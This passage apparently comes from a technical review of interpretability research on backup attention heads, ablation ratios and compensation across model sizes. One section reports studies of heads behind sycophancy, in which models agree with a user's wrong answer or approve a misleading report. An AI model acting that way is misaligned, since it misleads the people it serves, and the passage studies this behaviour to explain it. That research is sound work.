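*Compressed Sensing* also describes a contrast that looks like redundancy growing with model size. It tested the Llama models on MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and WMDP, a similar test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Removing one particular head from the 1B model lowered its MMLU score from 45.9% to 24.6%, about what guessing would give. In the 3B model, removing either of two heads had the same effect. The WMDP scores also fell to around chance. In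 the 8B model, removing the five heads that mattered most for each part of WMDP lowered scores by at most 3.2 points.

Ablating either of the two heads in the 3B model alone lowers MMLU by about 36 points, almost to the level of guessing, so the heads aren't backups for each other. Removing both could hardly do more damage, so their group-to-best ratio must be close to 1. The model apparently needs both, perhaps because a later component combines what they provide.

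The 8B model also has a single head that both tests depend on, the universal head in layer 1 described earlier. Removing it lowers MMLU from 68.0% to 23.2% and the biology part of WMDP from 72.5% to 25.1%. *Compressed Sensing* leaves this head out of the comparison because removing it also destroys performance on maths and coding. The smaller models have heads that matter mainly for multiple-choice knowledge questions, and the search found no such head in the 8B model. This is a difference in how specialised the heads are, and it doesn't show that the larger model has more substitutes.

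### More heads to share the work

Even when heads don't compensate for one another, the group-to-best ratio can rise with model size because a larger model has more heads that can contribute to the effect. If a quarter of a model's heads make equal, additive contributions, the group-to-best ratio is 36 in a model with 144 heads and 256 in one with 1,024, while the joint-to-sum ratio is 1 in both.

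Real heads contribute unequally, so the increase is usually smaller. If the second-best head has half the effect of the best, the third a third, and so on, the ratio for all heads together is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N

This ratio is 5.6 for 144 heads and 7.5 for 1,024. If each head instead has half the effect of the one before, the ratio stays below 2 however many heads the model has.

The number of contributors seems to rise with the number of heads. In Pythia, Gupta and colleagues counted "retrieval heads", a broad group that includes heads attending to the right name and heads linking the two mentions of the repeated name.

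| Model | All heads | Retrieval heads | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 98 | 26% |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 27 | 21% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 105 | 27% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,024 | 283 | 28% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,024 | 266 | 26% |

The share of heads that are retrieval heads stays around a quarter while the total number of heads varies eightfold. Pythia 1B is the most informative case because it has more parameters than Pythia 410M but only a third as many heads, and just over a quarter as many retrieval heads. A head counts as a retrieval head because of what it attends to, so many may contribute little. But a study that removed all of them could easily find a much higher group-to-best ratio in Pythia 6.9B than in Pythia 1B, even if the two models didn't differ in compensation.

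The connections between components show a similar pattern. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits for copying the word that followed an earlier sequence of five words. They removed connections one by one and kept those whose removal changed the model's output by more than a threshold. The circuit they used to set the threshold contained about 440 connections in Pythia 70M, 940 in Pythia 1B, which has few heads, and 2,100 in Pythia 1.4B. The 1.4B model looks more concentrated than the 70M model only when the connections are counted as a share of the total, which is 2.6% for the larger model and 33% for the smaller.

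Neither trend is reliable, because each model had its own threshold and using the next threshold up or down changes the size of a circuit two- or threefold. The circuits also contain connections that contribute little to copying. When Makou and colleagues extracted circuits separately for rare and common words, the circuits differed, but the part that most of them shared kept at least 99% of their performance in every model above 70M. A larger circuit may therefore contain more dispensable connections rather than a more distributed mechanism.

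### Heads that CLIP does better without

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) claim more directly that larger models have more redundant heads. In *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need*, they studied CLIP, a family of models that match images with captions, and searched for sets of heads to suppress so that the matching would improve. They suppressed 31% of the heads in the smallest image encoder, 34% in the middle one and 40% in the largest. The larger encoders also have more heads, with 144, 384 and 512 respectively.

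These heads are redundant in a different sense, because the search looked for heads that make the results worse rather than for backup heads. The search did not reward or penalise the number of heads removed, so a head with no effect could end up suppressed or active by chance. The rising share may therefore reflect how the search handled unimportant heads in larger models.

One of the study's smaller experiments does allow a group comparison. In a Chinese version of the smallest model, suppressing the most harmful head raised average recall, the share of searches that found the right image, from 79.9% to 81.1%. Suppressing every head that was harmful on its own raised it to 82.5%. The group's gain of 2.6 points was 2.2 times the best single gain of 1.2. But the five largest single gains sum to 4.6 points, so the joint-to-sum ratio is at most 0.57. Once one harmful head is suppressed, suppressing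 the others helps less. The ratio of 2.2 comes from many heads with overlapping effects and is not evidence that they compensate for one another.

### Compensation from 410M to 12B parameters

The best evidence on size comes from the main experiment by Gupta and colleagues, because it does similar amounts of damage to six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. They chose the heads using 1,000 IOI prompts and tested them on 2,000 others. In each model, they removed the retrieval heads with the largest direct contributions to the right name until they had eliminated about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. If removing a whole head would have exceeded that target, they weakened it instead.

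Without any response from the rest of the model, the logit difference would also fall by about 0.8. They split the gap between that prediction and the actual fall into separate sources:

actual fall = contribution removed − weaker suppression − change in other components − rescaling

The weaker suppression comes from heads like the negative name movers in GPT-2 small. The next table gives the removed contribution, the fall in the logit difference, and the share of the contribution that the model compensated for.

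| Model | Contribution removed | Actual fall | Share made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models made up for the whole loss and did slightly better than before, while the three larger ones made up for less than half. The recovery drops fairly abruptly between 1.4B and 2.8B, and with one training run per model it isn't clear why it drops there. This pattern goes against the common expectation that larger models are harder to damage because they have more backups.

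The trend also appears when the method changes. After removing ten heads from each model, Gupta and colleagues found that compensation fell from about 80% in Pythia 410M to 29% in Pythia 12B. When they instead left the heads in place but stored their weights with four bits of precision, the share of the damage that reached the output rose from 55% to 91% across the Pythia models, with some variation in between. In the OPT models, it rose from 41% at 125 million parameters to 98% at 6.7 billion. All of these tests use IOI, so the trend may not hold for other behaviours.

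Part of the explanation is that the larger models have less suppression to lose. The suppressing heads lower the intact logit difference by about 1.1 (a quarter) in Pythia 410M, but only by about 0.2 (5%) in Pythia 12B. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of small models raise the logit difference too far and later layers reduce it, while the largest models build it up more gradually. They counted only two suppressing heads in every model, so they may have missed some in the larger ones. Including those heads would change how the compensation is divided between sources, but not its total.

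In Pythia 410M, most of the compensation comes from weaker suppression, which accounts for 0.58 logits. In the 1B and 1.4B models, nearly all of it comes from other attention heads, which add 1.11 and 0.75 logits. In the three larger models, other heads add less than 0.1 logits.

Backup heads haven't disappeared from the larger models, though. Gupta and colleagues picked the smallest set of heads that supplied 90% of the positive response and held these heads at their normal outputs so that they couldn't respond. This caused further damage in every model:

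| Model | Heads in the set | Extra fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 9 | 0.15 |
| Pythia 1B | 1 | 0.10 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 14 | 0.38 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 19 | 0.84 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 0.11 |
| Pythia 12B | 34 | 0.30 |

Larger models spread the response over more heads, but the response doesn't rise or fall steadily with model size. In Pythia 12B, freezing the 34 heads removes 0.30 logits, even though all the remaining heads together add only 0.07 in the normal response. Gupta and colleagues raise the possibility that some heads help while others change in the opposite direction, but they haven't tested it.

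The study doesn't report the effect of removing each retrieval head alone, so it gives no group-to-best ratio. Lower compensation in the larger models should bring the effect of removing one head closer to that head's direct contribution, so single ablation may miss less there. But the ratio could still be higher in those models if retrieval is spread over more heads. An experiment could separate compensation from this spread by removing each retrieval head alone, then the whole group, and then the group together with the heads that respond to its removal.

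## Heads behind two behaviours: preferring prior knowledge to an image, and sycophancy

Unlike Gupta and colleagues' study, *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* reports the effects of single heads as well as groups, so the group-to-best ratio is available for all five of its models, which take both images and text. Several studies have ablated heads behind sycophancy, but their scores make the ratios harder to interpret.

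### Images that contradict what the model knows

The task uses images of common objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana. Each image comes with one prompt asking what colour the object generally is, which the model has to answer from prior knowledge ("yellow"), and another asking what colour it is here, which it has to answer from the image ("blue"). The study kept only the images on which a model got both answers right, which left between 73 and 212 of the 467 images, depending on the model.

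To find the heads that matter, the study ran each model on both prompts and copied one head's output at the last token from one run into the other. It did this in both directions and measured how far each copy moved the answer towards that of the source run. This gave each head two scores, which can be plotted as a point. Most points lie near zero. The study drew the line along which the points vary most and called a head "promoting" if it lay more than two standard deviations along that line in the positive direction. Between 8 and 24 heads per model qualified.

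The study then zeroed these heads while the model answered from prior knowledge, and counted how many answers flipped to the colour in the image.

| Model | Promoting heads | Flipped by the group | Flipped by the best head | Group-to-best ratio | Group excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL 3B | 9 | 84.9% | 41.1% | 2.1 | 43.8 |
| Qwen-VL 7B | 21 | 68.4% | 9.4% | 7.3 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 24 | 75.0% | 26.2% | 2.9 | 48.8 |
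| PaliGemma 3B | 8 | 95.9% | 58.7% | 1.6 | 37.2 |
| PaliGemma 10B | 12 | 88.7% | 18.1% | 4.9 | 70.6 |

### Answers that no single head can flip

The ratio compares totals, so it doesn't show whether the group and its best head flip the same answers. The input-by-input measure described earlier does. If G is the set of answers that the whole group flips, and S<sub>i</sub> the set that head i flips alone, the measure is

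share = |G \ (S<sub>1</sub> ∪ … ∪ S<sub>n</sub>)| / |G|

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* reports this share for two models. It is 85.5% in Qwen-VL 7B and 35.3% in PaliGemma 3B, where one head, L15H7, flips 60.3% of the answers that the group flips. That gives a group-to-best ratio of about 1.7. The table has 1.6 because L15H7 apparently also flips one answer that the group doesn't. The percentages convert into whole numbers of answers:

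| | Qwen-VL 7B | PaliGemma 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers tested | 212 | 121 |
| Flipped by the group | 145 | 116 |
| Of these, flipped by no single head | 124 | 41 |
| Of these, flipped by at least one head | 21 | 75 |
| Flipped by the best head | 20 | 71 |
| Flipped by the second head listed | 15 | 44 |

The single heads mostly flip the same answers. In PaliGemma 3B, L15H7 flips 70 of the 116 answers, and the other seven heads add only five more. In Qwen-VL 7B, the 21 heads tested one at a time flip a combined total of only 21 of the group's answers, while the best head alone flips 20 answers. These are probably the answers where the usual colour was only slightly ahead, so almost any loss was enough to flip them.

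Because of this overlap, the input-by-input measure adds little information beyond the ratio here. If the group flips everything its best head flips, the share can be at most 1 − 1/R, where R is the group-to-best ratio. The limits are 86% for Qwen-VL 7B and 39% for PaliGemma 3B, and both reported shares are just below them. For the other three models, the limits are 52% (Qwen-VL 3B), 65% (LLaVA-NeXT) and 80% (PaliGemma 10B).

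### What a flip leaves out

Even when heads' effects simply add, ablating the group can flip answers that ablating any single head does not, because a flip count ignores reductions in the lead that are too small to change the answer. The margins fit that explanation. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* found that ablating single heads lowered the lead of the usual colour by 0.2 to 1.7 points even when the answer stayed the same. If ablating each of the 21 heads in Qwen-VL 7B lowers the lead by at least 0.2 points and the effects add, ablating all of them lowers it by at least 4.2. That is enough to flip an answer with a lead of 3, which ablating any single head could not flip.

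The study calls such answers "compensated", which is a stronger claim than these data support. Reporting how far the group ablation lowers the lead could settle the question. Dividing that reduction by the sum of the 21 single reductions would give a joint-to-sum ratio in logits.

The copying experiment gives one hint of backup. Copying a single promoting head's output from the prior-knowledge run into the image run flipped 26.9% to 74.0% of answers, whereas zeroing a single head in Qwen-VL 7B flipped at most 9.4%. A head that can produce a behaviour but isn't needed for it looks like one input to an OR gate. However, copying is the stronger intervention, because it replaces the head's output for the image prompt with its output for the prior-knowledge prompt, while zeroing only removes the output.

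The promoting heads also do different jobs, which makes any single ratio harder to interpret. A few late heads write the colour itself, while most earlier ones affect the answer without writing it, presumably by changing what later heads do. In PaliGemma 3B, L15H7 is in an earlier layer than the other seven promoting heads, so they may form a serial chain that depends on it. That would explain why one head accounts for so much of the group's effect. Ablating L15H7 together with each of the others and measuring the result in logits would test this.

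### Larger models and other possible causes

In both families with two sizes, the larger model has the higher ratio, rising from 2.1 to 7.3 in Qwen-VL and from 1.6 to 4.9 in PaliGemma. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* attributes differences in redundancy to architecture, but the two models for which it gives the input-by-input share differ in size as well as family, and the ratio varies threefold within the PaliGemma family.

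This is some of the better evidence that single ablation misses more in larger models, but much weaker evidence that larger models have more backups. The larger models also have larger promoting groups, with 21 heads against 9 and 12 against 8, so the effect may simply be spread across more heads. The usual colour may also lead by a wider margin in larger models. Each model was tested on its own set of images, so the difficulty may differ too.

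The study has no random-head control, but it did ablate the promoting heads while the model answered from the image. This changed only 0.8% to 7.5% of answers, so the model could still name colours without those heads. This result can't fully replace a control, because answers from the image may have a wider margin and so withstand more damage of any kind. An earlier study of the same conflict, *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), compared how strongly 20 chosen heads and 20 random ones attend to the relevant object, but it didn't compare the effects of ablating them.

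A second dataset, with images such as a snowplough clearing sand, shows that the heads aren't specific to colour. The same procedure found most of the same heads, including all 12 in PaliGemma 10B. Ablating the groups found this way flipped 38% to 59% of answers from prior knowledge and 4% to 14% of answers from the image. Each model had only 17 to 33 usable images, and the study chose and tested the groups on those same images.

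*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* concludes that models answer from the image by default and that a small set of heads overrides this. I think the evidence for the override is strong. The claim about the default rests partly on how few of the answers from the image could be changed by ablation. A separate search looked for heads that read the colour from the image, and ablating those heads flipped between 1.8% and 40.6% of these answers. But the effect of ablating the group would also be small if heads outside it could read the colour, and answering from the image would then be more redundant than answering from prior knowledge.

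### Three modes of sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B

PaliGemma 10B uses Gemma-2-9B as its language model, and the sycophancy experiment that produced the pair with a joint-to-sum ratio of 0.235 used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B. The researchers compared three modes of sycophancy:

- passive affiliative, which means agreeing to keep a relationship warm
- strategic ingratiation, which means agreeing to win approval or some other reward
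- defensive conflict-avoidant, which means agreeing because disagreement feels risky

They wrote a persona for each mode and had the model respond in character to 948 situations, such as a manager asking for approval of a misleading report. They then zeroed heads in six of the model's 42 layers, which contain 96 of its 672 heads. They scored the effect as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities before and after zeroing.

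The next table shows results for pairs of heads in the passive affiliative mode. Five of the pairs involve only four heads, so their sums determine each head's single effect and therefore each pair's group-to-best ratio. For the remaining pair, we can only give a range for the ratio.

| Pair | Sum of single effects | Joint effect | Joint-to-sum ratio | Group-to-best ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L22H3, L22H9 | 0.018 | 0.032 | 1.74 | 3.3 |
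| L22H9, L26H6 | 0.012 | 0.018 | 1.51 | 1.9 |
| L22H3, L26H6 | 0.011 | 0.015 | 1.43 | 1.8 |
| L18H5, L22H9 | 0.016 | 0.004 | 0.28 | 0.5 |
| L22H10, L22H11 | 0.019 | 0.004 | 0.24 | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| L18H5, L22H3 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.16 | 0.3 |

### Are the heads mutually substitutable?

The researchers describe L18H5, L22H10 and L22H11 as "mutually substitutable" backups because the ratios for pairs containing them are so low. But in an ablation experiment, backup would produce high ratios. Removing L22H9 alone has an effect of about 0.0095, and removing L18H5 as well cuts that effect by more than half, to about 0.0044.

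The ratios may not reflect any interaction between the heads at all, because KL divergence doesn't add up even when the heads' contributions to the logits do. Let Δ be the changes that an ablation makes to the logits. For small changes,

KL ≈ ½ Var(Δ)

where the variance is taken over the vocabulary, weighted by the model's original probabilities. If two ablations make changes Δ<sub>1</sub> and Δ<sub>2</sub> that simply add, the joint divergence is

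KL<sub>12</sub> ≈ KL<sub>1</sub> + KL<sub>2</sub> + Cov(Δ<sub>1</sub>, Δ<sub>2</sub>)

When the two single effects are equal, the joint-to-sum ratio is 1 + ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two sets of changes. The ratio is 2 if both ablations shift the logits identically, 1 if the shifts are unrelated, and 0 if they cancel. It also stays between 0 and 2 when the effects are unequal.

All six pairs fall within that range, so each result is compatible with two heads that never affect each other. A "synergistic" pair may just push the predictions in similar directions, and a "redundant" pair may push them in opposite directions. Measuring the logit of one relevant token, or the difference between the logits of two, would avoid this problem.

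### Six heads and ten heads

The researchers also ablated two larger groups, which they call the top six and the top ten. The last column compares the effect of ablating the top ten heads with that of zeroing a full layer.

| Mode | Six heads, joint effect | Six heads, joint-to-sum ratio | Ten heads, joint effect | Ten heads, joint-to-sum ratio | Share of full-layer effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
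| Passive affiliative | 0.006 | 0.18 | 0.070 | 0.96 | 4.4% |
| Strategic ingratiation | 0.002 | 0.17 | 0.052 | 1.48 | 1.6% |
| Defensive conflict-avoidant | 0.004 | 0.24 | 0.061 | 1.27 | 1.7% |

For six heads, the group-to-best ratio is at most six times the joint-to-sum ratio. In the first two modes, it could therefore reach 1 only if the six heads had almost equal effects, so removing all six probably did less damage than removing the most important one. Partial cancellation would also explain this.

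Removing ten heads instead of six multiplies the joint effect by 12 to 22. If the ten include the six, the four extra heads have larger single effects on average than the original six, so "top six" can't mean the six most damaging heads. In the passive affiliative mode, the four extra heads' single effects sum to 0.040, but removing them after the other six adds 0.064. The ratio of 0.96 for all ten therefore combines a strongly subadditive group of six with four heads that do more damage once those six are gone, and isn't evidence that the ten heads' effects are independent.

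The researchers take the 1.6% to 4.4% as evidence that the computation is widely distributed. They may be right, but a small share of the full-layer effect is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, zeroing a layer disrupts grammar, vocabulary and everything else the layer supports, so most of the full-layer effect may be unrelated to sycophancy. Second, KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the logits. If that held for large changes, 4.4% of the divergence would correspond to about 21% of the change in the logits, and 1.6% to about 13%. The full-layer divergences are too large for this approximation to be accurate, but the divergence percentages probably understate the ten heads' importance.

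The figures also do not establish that these are the right ten heads. The search covered only 6 of the 42 layers, and a head can change the next token without making the reply more or less sycophantic. One of the main heads, L22H10, attends more to the persona description in all three modes, so it may help the model follow any persona. The experiment already used a language model to rate complete replies for sycophancy. A far better test of the group would be to rate replies generated without the ten heads in the same way, and compare them with replies generated without ten random heads from the same layers.

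### Measuring agreement directly

Other experiments measure whether the model agrees with the user. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, gave a model multiple-choice science questions with and without a wrong opinion from the user, such as "I believe the answer is (B)". They kept only questions where the model was right without the opinion and switched to the user's answer with it, so its accuracy with the opinion present started at zero.

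In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing one head that carries the user's opinion raised accuracy on questions that include the opinion by up to 44 points. It lowered accuracy on the same questions without the opinion by at most 6 points. Copying in the outputs of four heads from a run without the opinion cut sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%, a fall of 86.5 points. Dividing 86.5 by 44 gives a ratio of about 2. This ratio is rough because the 86.5 points come from copying and count answers that stop agreeing with the user, while the 44 points come from zeroing and count correct answers.

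Chen and colleagues found the opinion signal spread over more heads in Gemma-2-9B. Sycophancy may therefore be distributed across heads in that model, although the KL ratios are poor evidence for this.

Their results also show that the right group depends on how the user applies pressure. In Llama-3.1-8B, eight of the ten most important early heads stayed the same when the user described the wrong answer in other words, or stated it only after the model had answered. Only four stayed the same when the user just asked "Are you sure?" A group chosen using stated opinions could therefore have little effect on sycophancy in response to that question, even if its members don't compensate for one another.

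Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied heads with the opposite role, which respond to false statements and make the model less likely to agree with them. Ablating these heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual statements barely changed. In Llama-3.1-70B, ablating 57 such heads had no more effect than ablating random ones. Pandey interprets this difference as a shift from concentrated to redundant processing as models grow.

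The group sizes make that comparison less clear. Pandey picked heads from the top √N for each task, where N is the number of heads in the model, so a smaller share of heads was eligible in larger models. The final groups contain 13 of 208 heads in Gemma-2-2B (6%) and 57 of 5,120 in Llama-3.1-70B (1%). As in the induction tests, the larger model may simply have kept more of its relevant heads.

There is better evidence that the 70B models have other sources for the same signal. Restoring the chosen heads' normal outputs in an altered run brought back the behaviour, but ablating them did not remove it. An OR gate would produce this pattern. In Llama-3.3-70B, a later version of the same model, Pandey also removed the direction associated with sycophancy from the whole residual stream, regardless of which components had written it, and sycophancy rose by 27 points. A researcher could test whether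 the other sources are backups by removing the 57 heads and measuring whether the remaining heads then write more in that direction.

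## Finding circuits when single ablation misses their members

The test suggested above for Llama-3.3-70B, which removes the known heads and measures how the others change, is also a general way to search for backups. Researchers need such a method because testing every group takes too long as the groups get larger. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, one round of single ablations on the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took three minutes on one GPU with 48 prompts. At that speed, testing all 523,776 pairs would take about 26 hours, every group of three about a year, and every group of four about 250 years.

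### Removing the known heads first

The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, called CoAx, starts from a primary set, the heads that a researcher already believes carry the behaviour. It then works in four steps:

1. Run the intact model and record its logits for the whole vocabulary.
2. Ablate each of the other heads alone and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the whole primary set. With it still missing, ablate each of the other heads again and record how the logits change this time.
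4. Rank the heads by how much the size of their effect has grown.

Let d<sub>u</sub> be the change in the logits from ablating head u in the intact model, and d<sub>u|S</sub> the change from ablating it after the primary set S has gone. The score is

growth<sub>u</sub> = Var(d<sub>u|S</sub>) − Var(d<sub>u</sub>)

averaged over prompts. The variance runs over the vocabulary and weights each token by its probability in the intact model. For small changes it is twice the KL divergence, as in the sycophancy experiments. It ignores any shift common to all logits, and it doesn't require a right answer.

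A head that matters equally before and after the removal scores zero, while a backup scores high. The score also separates backups from the suppressors described earlier, which the interaction between two heads can't do. When the primary head was removed in that example, the backup's effect went from 0 to 3 and the suppressor's from −3 to 0. The squared effects go from 0 to 9 and from 9 to 0, so the backup rises in the ranking and the suppressor falls.

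Squaring favours heads that were already strong. A head whose effect grows from 3 to 3.5 scores 3.25, while a dormant head whose effect grows from 0 to 1.5 scores 2.25. This may be why a variant that divides the two variances instead of subtracting them did slightly better at finding the backups in GPT-2 small. But the variant, like the group-to-best ratio, becomes unstable when the first effect is close to zero.

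### Why scores from the intact model can fail

*Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that some backups are impossible to find from certain measurements of the intact model. The proof uses a small imaginary model with the logits

z = z<sub>base</sub> + [q + (1 − q)b]w

Here w is a set of logit changes that favours the right answer. The primary set supplies q, which is 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is missing. The backup's activity is b, which is 1 unless the backup is ablated. The model also contains an irrelevant head, which has an activity of 1 and no effect on the logits.

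When q is 1, the term containing b vanishes, so ablating either the backup or the irrelevant head changes nothing. The gradient of the logits is also zero for both heads, and their activity is the same. Any score computed from these three measurements is therefore the same for both. When q is 0, ablating the backup removes w, while ablating the irrelevant head still changes nothing.

The proof doesn't cover some things a researcher could measure in an intact model, such as what a head attends to. In GPT-2 small, the documented backups attend to the right name about six times as strongly as other heads do, and ranking heads by this attention alone identifies the backups very well. But this method requires knowing in advance what a backup for this task would attend to.

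### Interactions among three heads

The growth in a head's effect has an exact meaning in terms of interactions. For three heads, the interaction is whatever the single heads and pairs leave unexplained:

I<sub>ABC</sub> = e(ABC) − e(AB) − e(AC) − e(BC) + e(A) + e(B) + e(C)

Suppose A and B are primary heads and C is a backup, with these effects on the score:

| Heads removed | Effect | Part not explained by smaller groups |
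|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 3 | 1 |
| A and C | 2 | 1 |
| B and C | 2 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 8 | 3 |

The last column adds up to 8, the joint effect. C has no effect on its own, but removing it when A and B are already missing increases the effect by 8 − 3 = 5. This increase is the sum of every part that involves C (0 + 1 + 1 + 3). Testing C with A and then with B would reveal only 2 of the 5. CoAx measures all 5 with one extra ablation, however many heads the primary set contains.

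In GPT-2 small, the parts that involve three or more heads seem to matter little for finding the backups. A pairs-only version of the method did almost as well, though it needed 567 model runs instead of 283.

A single total also doesn't show which primary head a backup replaces. If C's interaction were +2 with A and −2 with B, and the three-way part were zero, C's effect wouldn't grow if A and B were removed together. Removing them one at a time would show the two interactions separately.

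### Results on GPT-2 small

With the three name movers as the primary set, CoAx ranked the other 141 heads in GPT-2 small, including the eight that Wang and colleagues identified as backups. Its ROC-AUC (the same measure as the Geneformer study's AUROC) was 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best of the gradient and ablation scores from the intact model. Of the 8 × 133 = 1,064 possible pairs of a backup and a non-backup head, CoAx ranked about 63 in the wrong order, and the best intact-model score about 356.

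A ranking can have a high ROC-AUC for the published backup heads and still put many other heads near the top. CoAx's top eight heads included four of the backups, and its top 20 included about six. The other highly ranked heads aren't necessarily mistakes, since about half of the compensation in this circuit comes from heads outside the published list.

The ranking depends on which heads are missing, not only on how badly the model is impaired. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* used the 16 matched random sets described earlier instead of the name movers, the ROC-AUC averaged 0.40, slightly worse than chance. Using only one of the three name movers still gave 0.94. Adding irrelevant heads to the correct set did more harm, lowering the ROC-AUC to 0.92 with one head and 0.74 with four. Starting with too few primary heads is therefore safer than starting with too many.

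Finding backups should also make a circuit more complete. To test this, *Conditional Co-Ablation* removed the name movers from the full model and from a circuit without the backups, and compared how far the logit difference fell in each. The two falls differed by 0.47. Adding CoAx's top eight heads to the circuit reduced this gap to 0.24, while adding eight random heads left it at 0.50. But adding heads ranked by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect before it, reduced the gap to 0.18, even though that ranking had an ROC-AUC of only 0.758. A circuit can evidently match the model's overall response without containing the right heads.

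CoAx did less well on a stricter test, which removed the name movers together with CoAx's top eight heads and compared the logit difference on each prompt with the result of removing the name movers and the documented backups. The two differed by 0.99 on average, against 1.24 when eight random heads replaced CoAx's. *Conditional Co-Ablation* calls this a close match, which seems generous because removing the documented heads lowers the logit difference by only 1.30.

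### Other mechanisms and other models

No other circuit has a published list of backups, so the wider tests used a different standard. Each test removed a primary set and then froze one other head at a time, as in the earlier test of the backups. The further fall in the score was counted as that head's share of the repair. The tests covered four kinds of primary head, with three prompt formats each.

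CoAx's ranking agreed with the measured repair in 11 of the 12 cases, but weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.123. The average was 0.204 for name movers, 0.193 for induction heads, 0.066 for S-inhibition heads and 0.030 for heads that detect duplicate tokens. Most heads may repair almost nothing, which would make their order largely random and lower the correlation. Still, the strong result for the eight documented backups doesn't show that CoAx can predict repair in general.

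The last test covered induction in eight other models. Each model's four main induction heads formed the primary set, each method selected ten more, and all 14 were removed. The next table shows the resulting damage divided by the damage from removing the same four heads and ten random ones.

| Model | CoAx | Single ablation | Corrected gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
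| Pythia 410M | 6.6 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 5.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | 4.6 | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.5 | 3.2 | 22.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 2.8 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.9 | 3.8 | 2.1 |

CoAx beat random selection in all eight models, but single ablation beat CoAx in three. Averaged over the six model families, CoAx scored 6.7 and single ablation 4.2. Without Qwen2.5-7B, the averages are 3.6 and 4.4, so CoAx's higher average comes from one model. Another limitation is that the test measures total damage, and ablating a set of ordinary induction heads could do a lot of damage even if none of them is a backup.

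### Where the primary set comes from

CoAx's main limit is that someone has to supply the primary set. Single ablation may not find this set, since removing even all three name movers does little damage. The name movers' direct contribution to the logits is a better guide, because it is large in the intact model whether or not other heads could replace it.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* tried something similar. It selected the heads that attend to the right name and tend to copy names, then took the three with the largest direct contributions. These were the three known name movers. The approach should work for heads that write an answer directly to the residual stream, but it is unlikely to work for a head such as 4.11, which records the preceding token and affects the answer only through later heads.

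### Comparing removal with restoration

Another approach needs no primary set, because it tests each head twice. Researchers call the two experiments noising, which inserts the head's output from an altered prompt into a normal run, and denoising, the restoring experiment described earlier. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that their results differ by exactly the interaction between the head and the rest of the model:

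effect of removing = effect of restoring + interaction

In the earlier two-head models, the interaction is −8 for each head when the two are full backups for each other, and +8 for each head in the serial chain. A negative value suggests that something else can compensate for the head's removal, while a positive value suggests that the head depends on other heads.

In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a negative interaction for name mover 9.9 and a positive one for S-inhibition head 8.6. Negative interactions explain why backup heads look unimportant when removed one at a time. But ranking heads by restoration alone misses different heads. Those that detect duplicate names or record the preceding token score near zero because they need other heads to be working too.

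The result depends heavily on the altered prompt. When that prompt swapped the two names, the rankings from removing and restoring correlated at 0.919 in GPT-2 small. When it used three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction can't exceed the product of three quantities: how far the head's output moves between the prompts, how far the rest of the model moves, and how sharply the score curves in between. If the prompts are nearly identical, even a head with a good substitute may show almost no interaction.

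Comparing removal with restoration can also miss a backup that responds to the primary head at a fixed rate, as Ahmad and colleagues believe many do. Suppose a primary head adds 4 to the score, and a later head adds 3 minus three-quarters of whatever the primary head adds. On the normal prompt, the later head adds 3 − 3 = 0. On the altered prompt, neither head has anything to copy, so both add 0. The later head's output is the same on both prompts, so replacing one output with the other changes nothing in either experiment. If the primary head were removed first, the later head would show an effect of 3.

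Single-head results also don't predict what happens to a large group. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by 3.68, less than when they replaced only the 26 heads in the published circuit. Once the circuit's heads are replaced, the remaining heads must on balance lower the logit of the right name relative to the wrong one.

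### Sorting connections into gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* sorts the connections between components by running a circuit search twice, once removing information and once restoring it. Connections that appear only in the removal search belong to AND gates, those that appear only in the restoration search belong to OR gates, and those that appear in both belong to ADDER gates. The two searches must return about the same number of connections, because if one returns far more, the surplus will include ADDER connections, and the sorting will mislabel them.

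Tests on IOI in GPT-2 small supported the labels fairly well. Removing one connection from an OR gate had little effect. Removing one connection from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, while for ADDER gates, removing two did clearly more damage than removing one. The heads that feed an OR gate also nearly always have the same function in Wang and colleagues' account, as expected of backups, whereas those that feed an AND gate usually have different functions.

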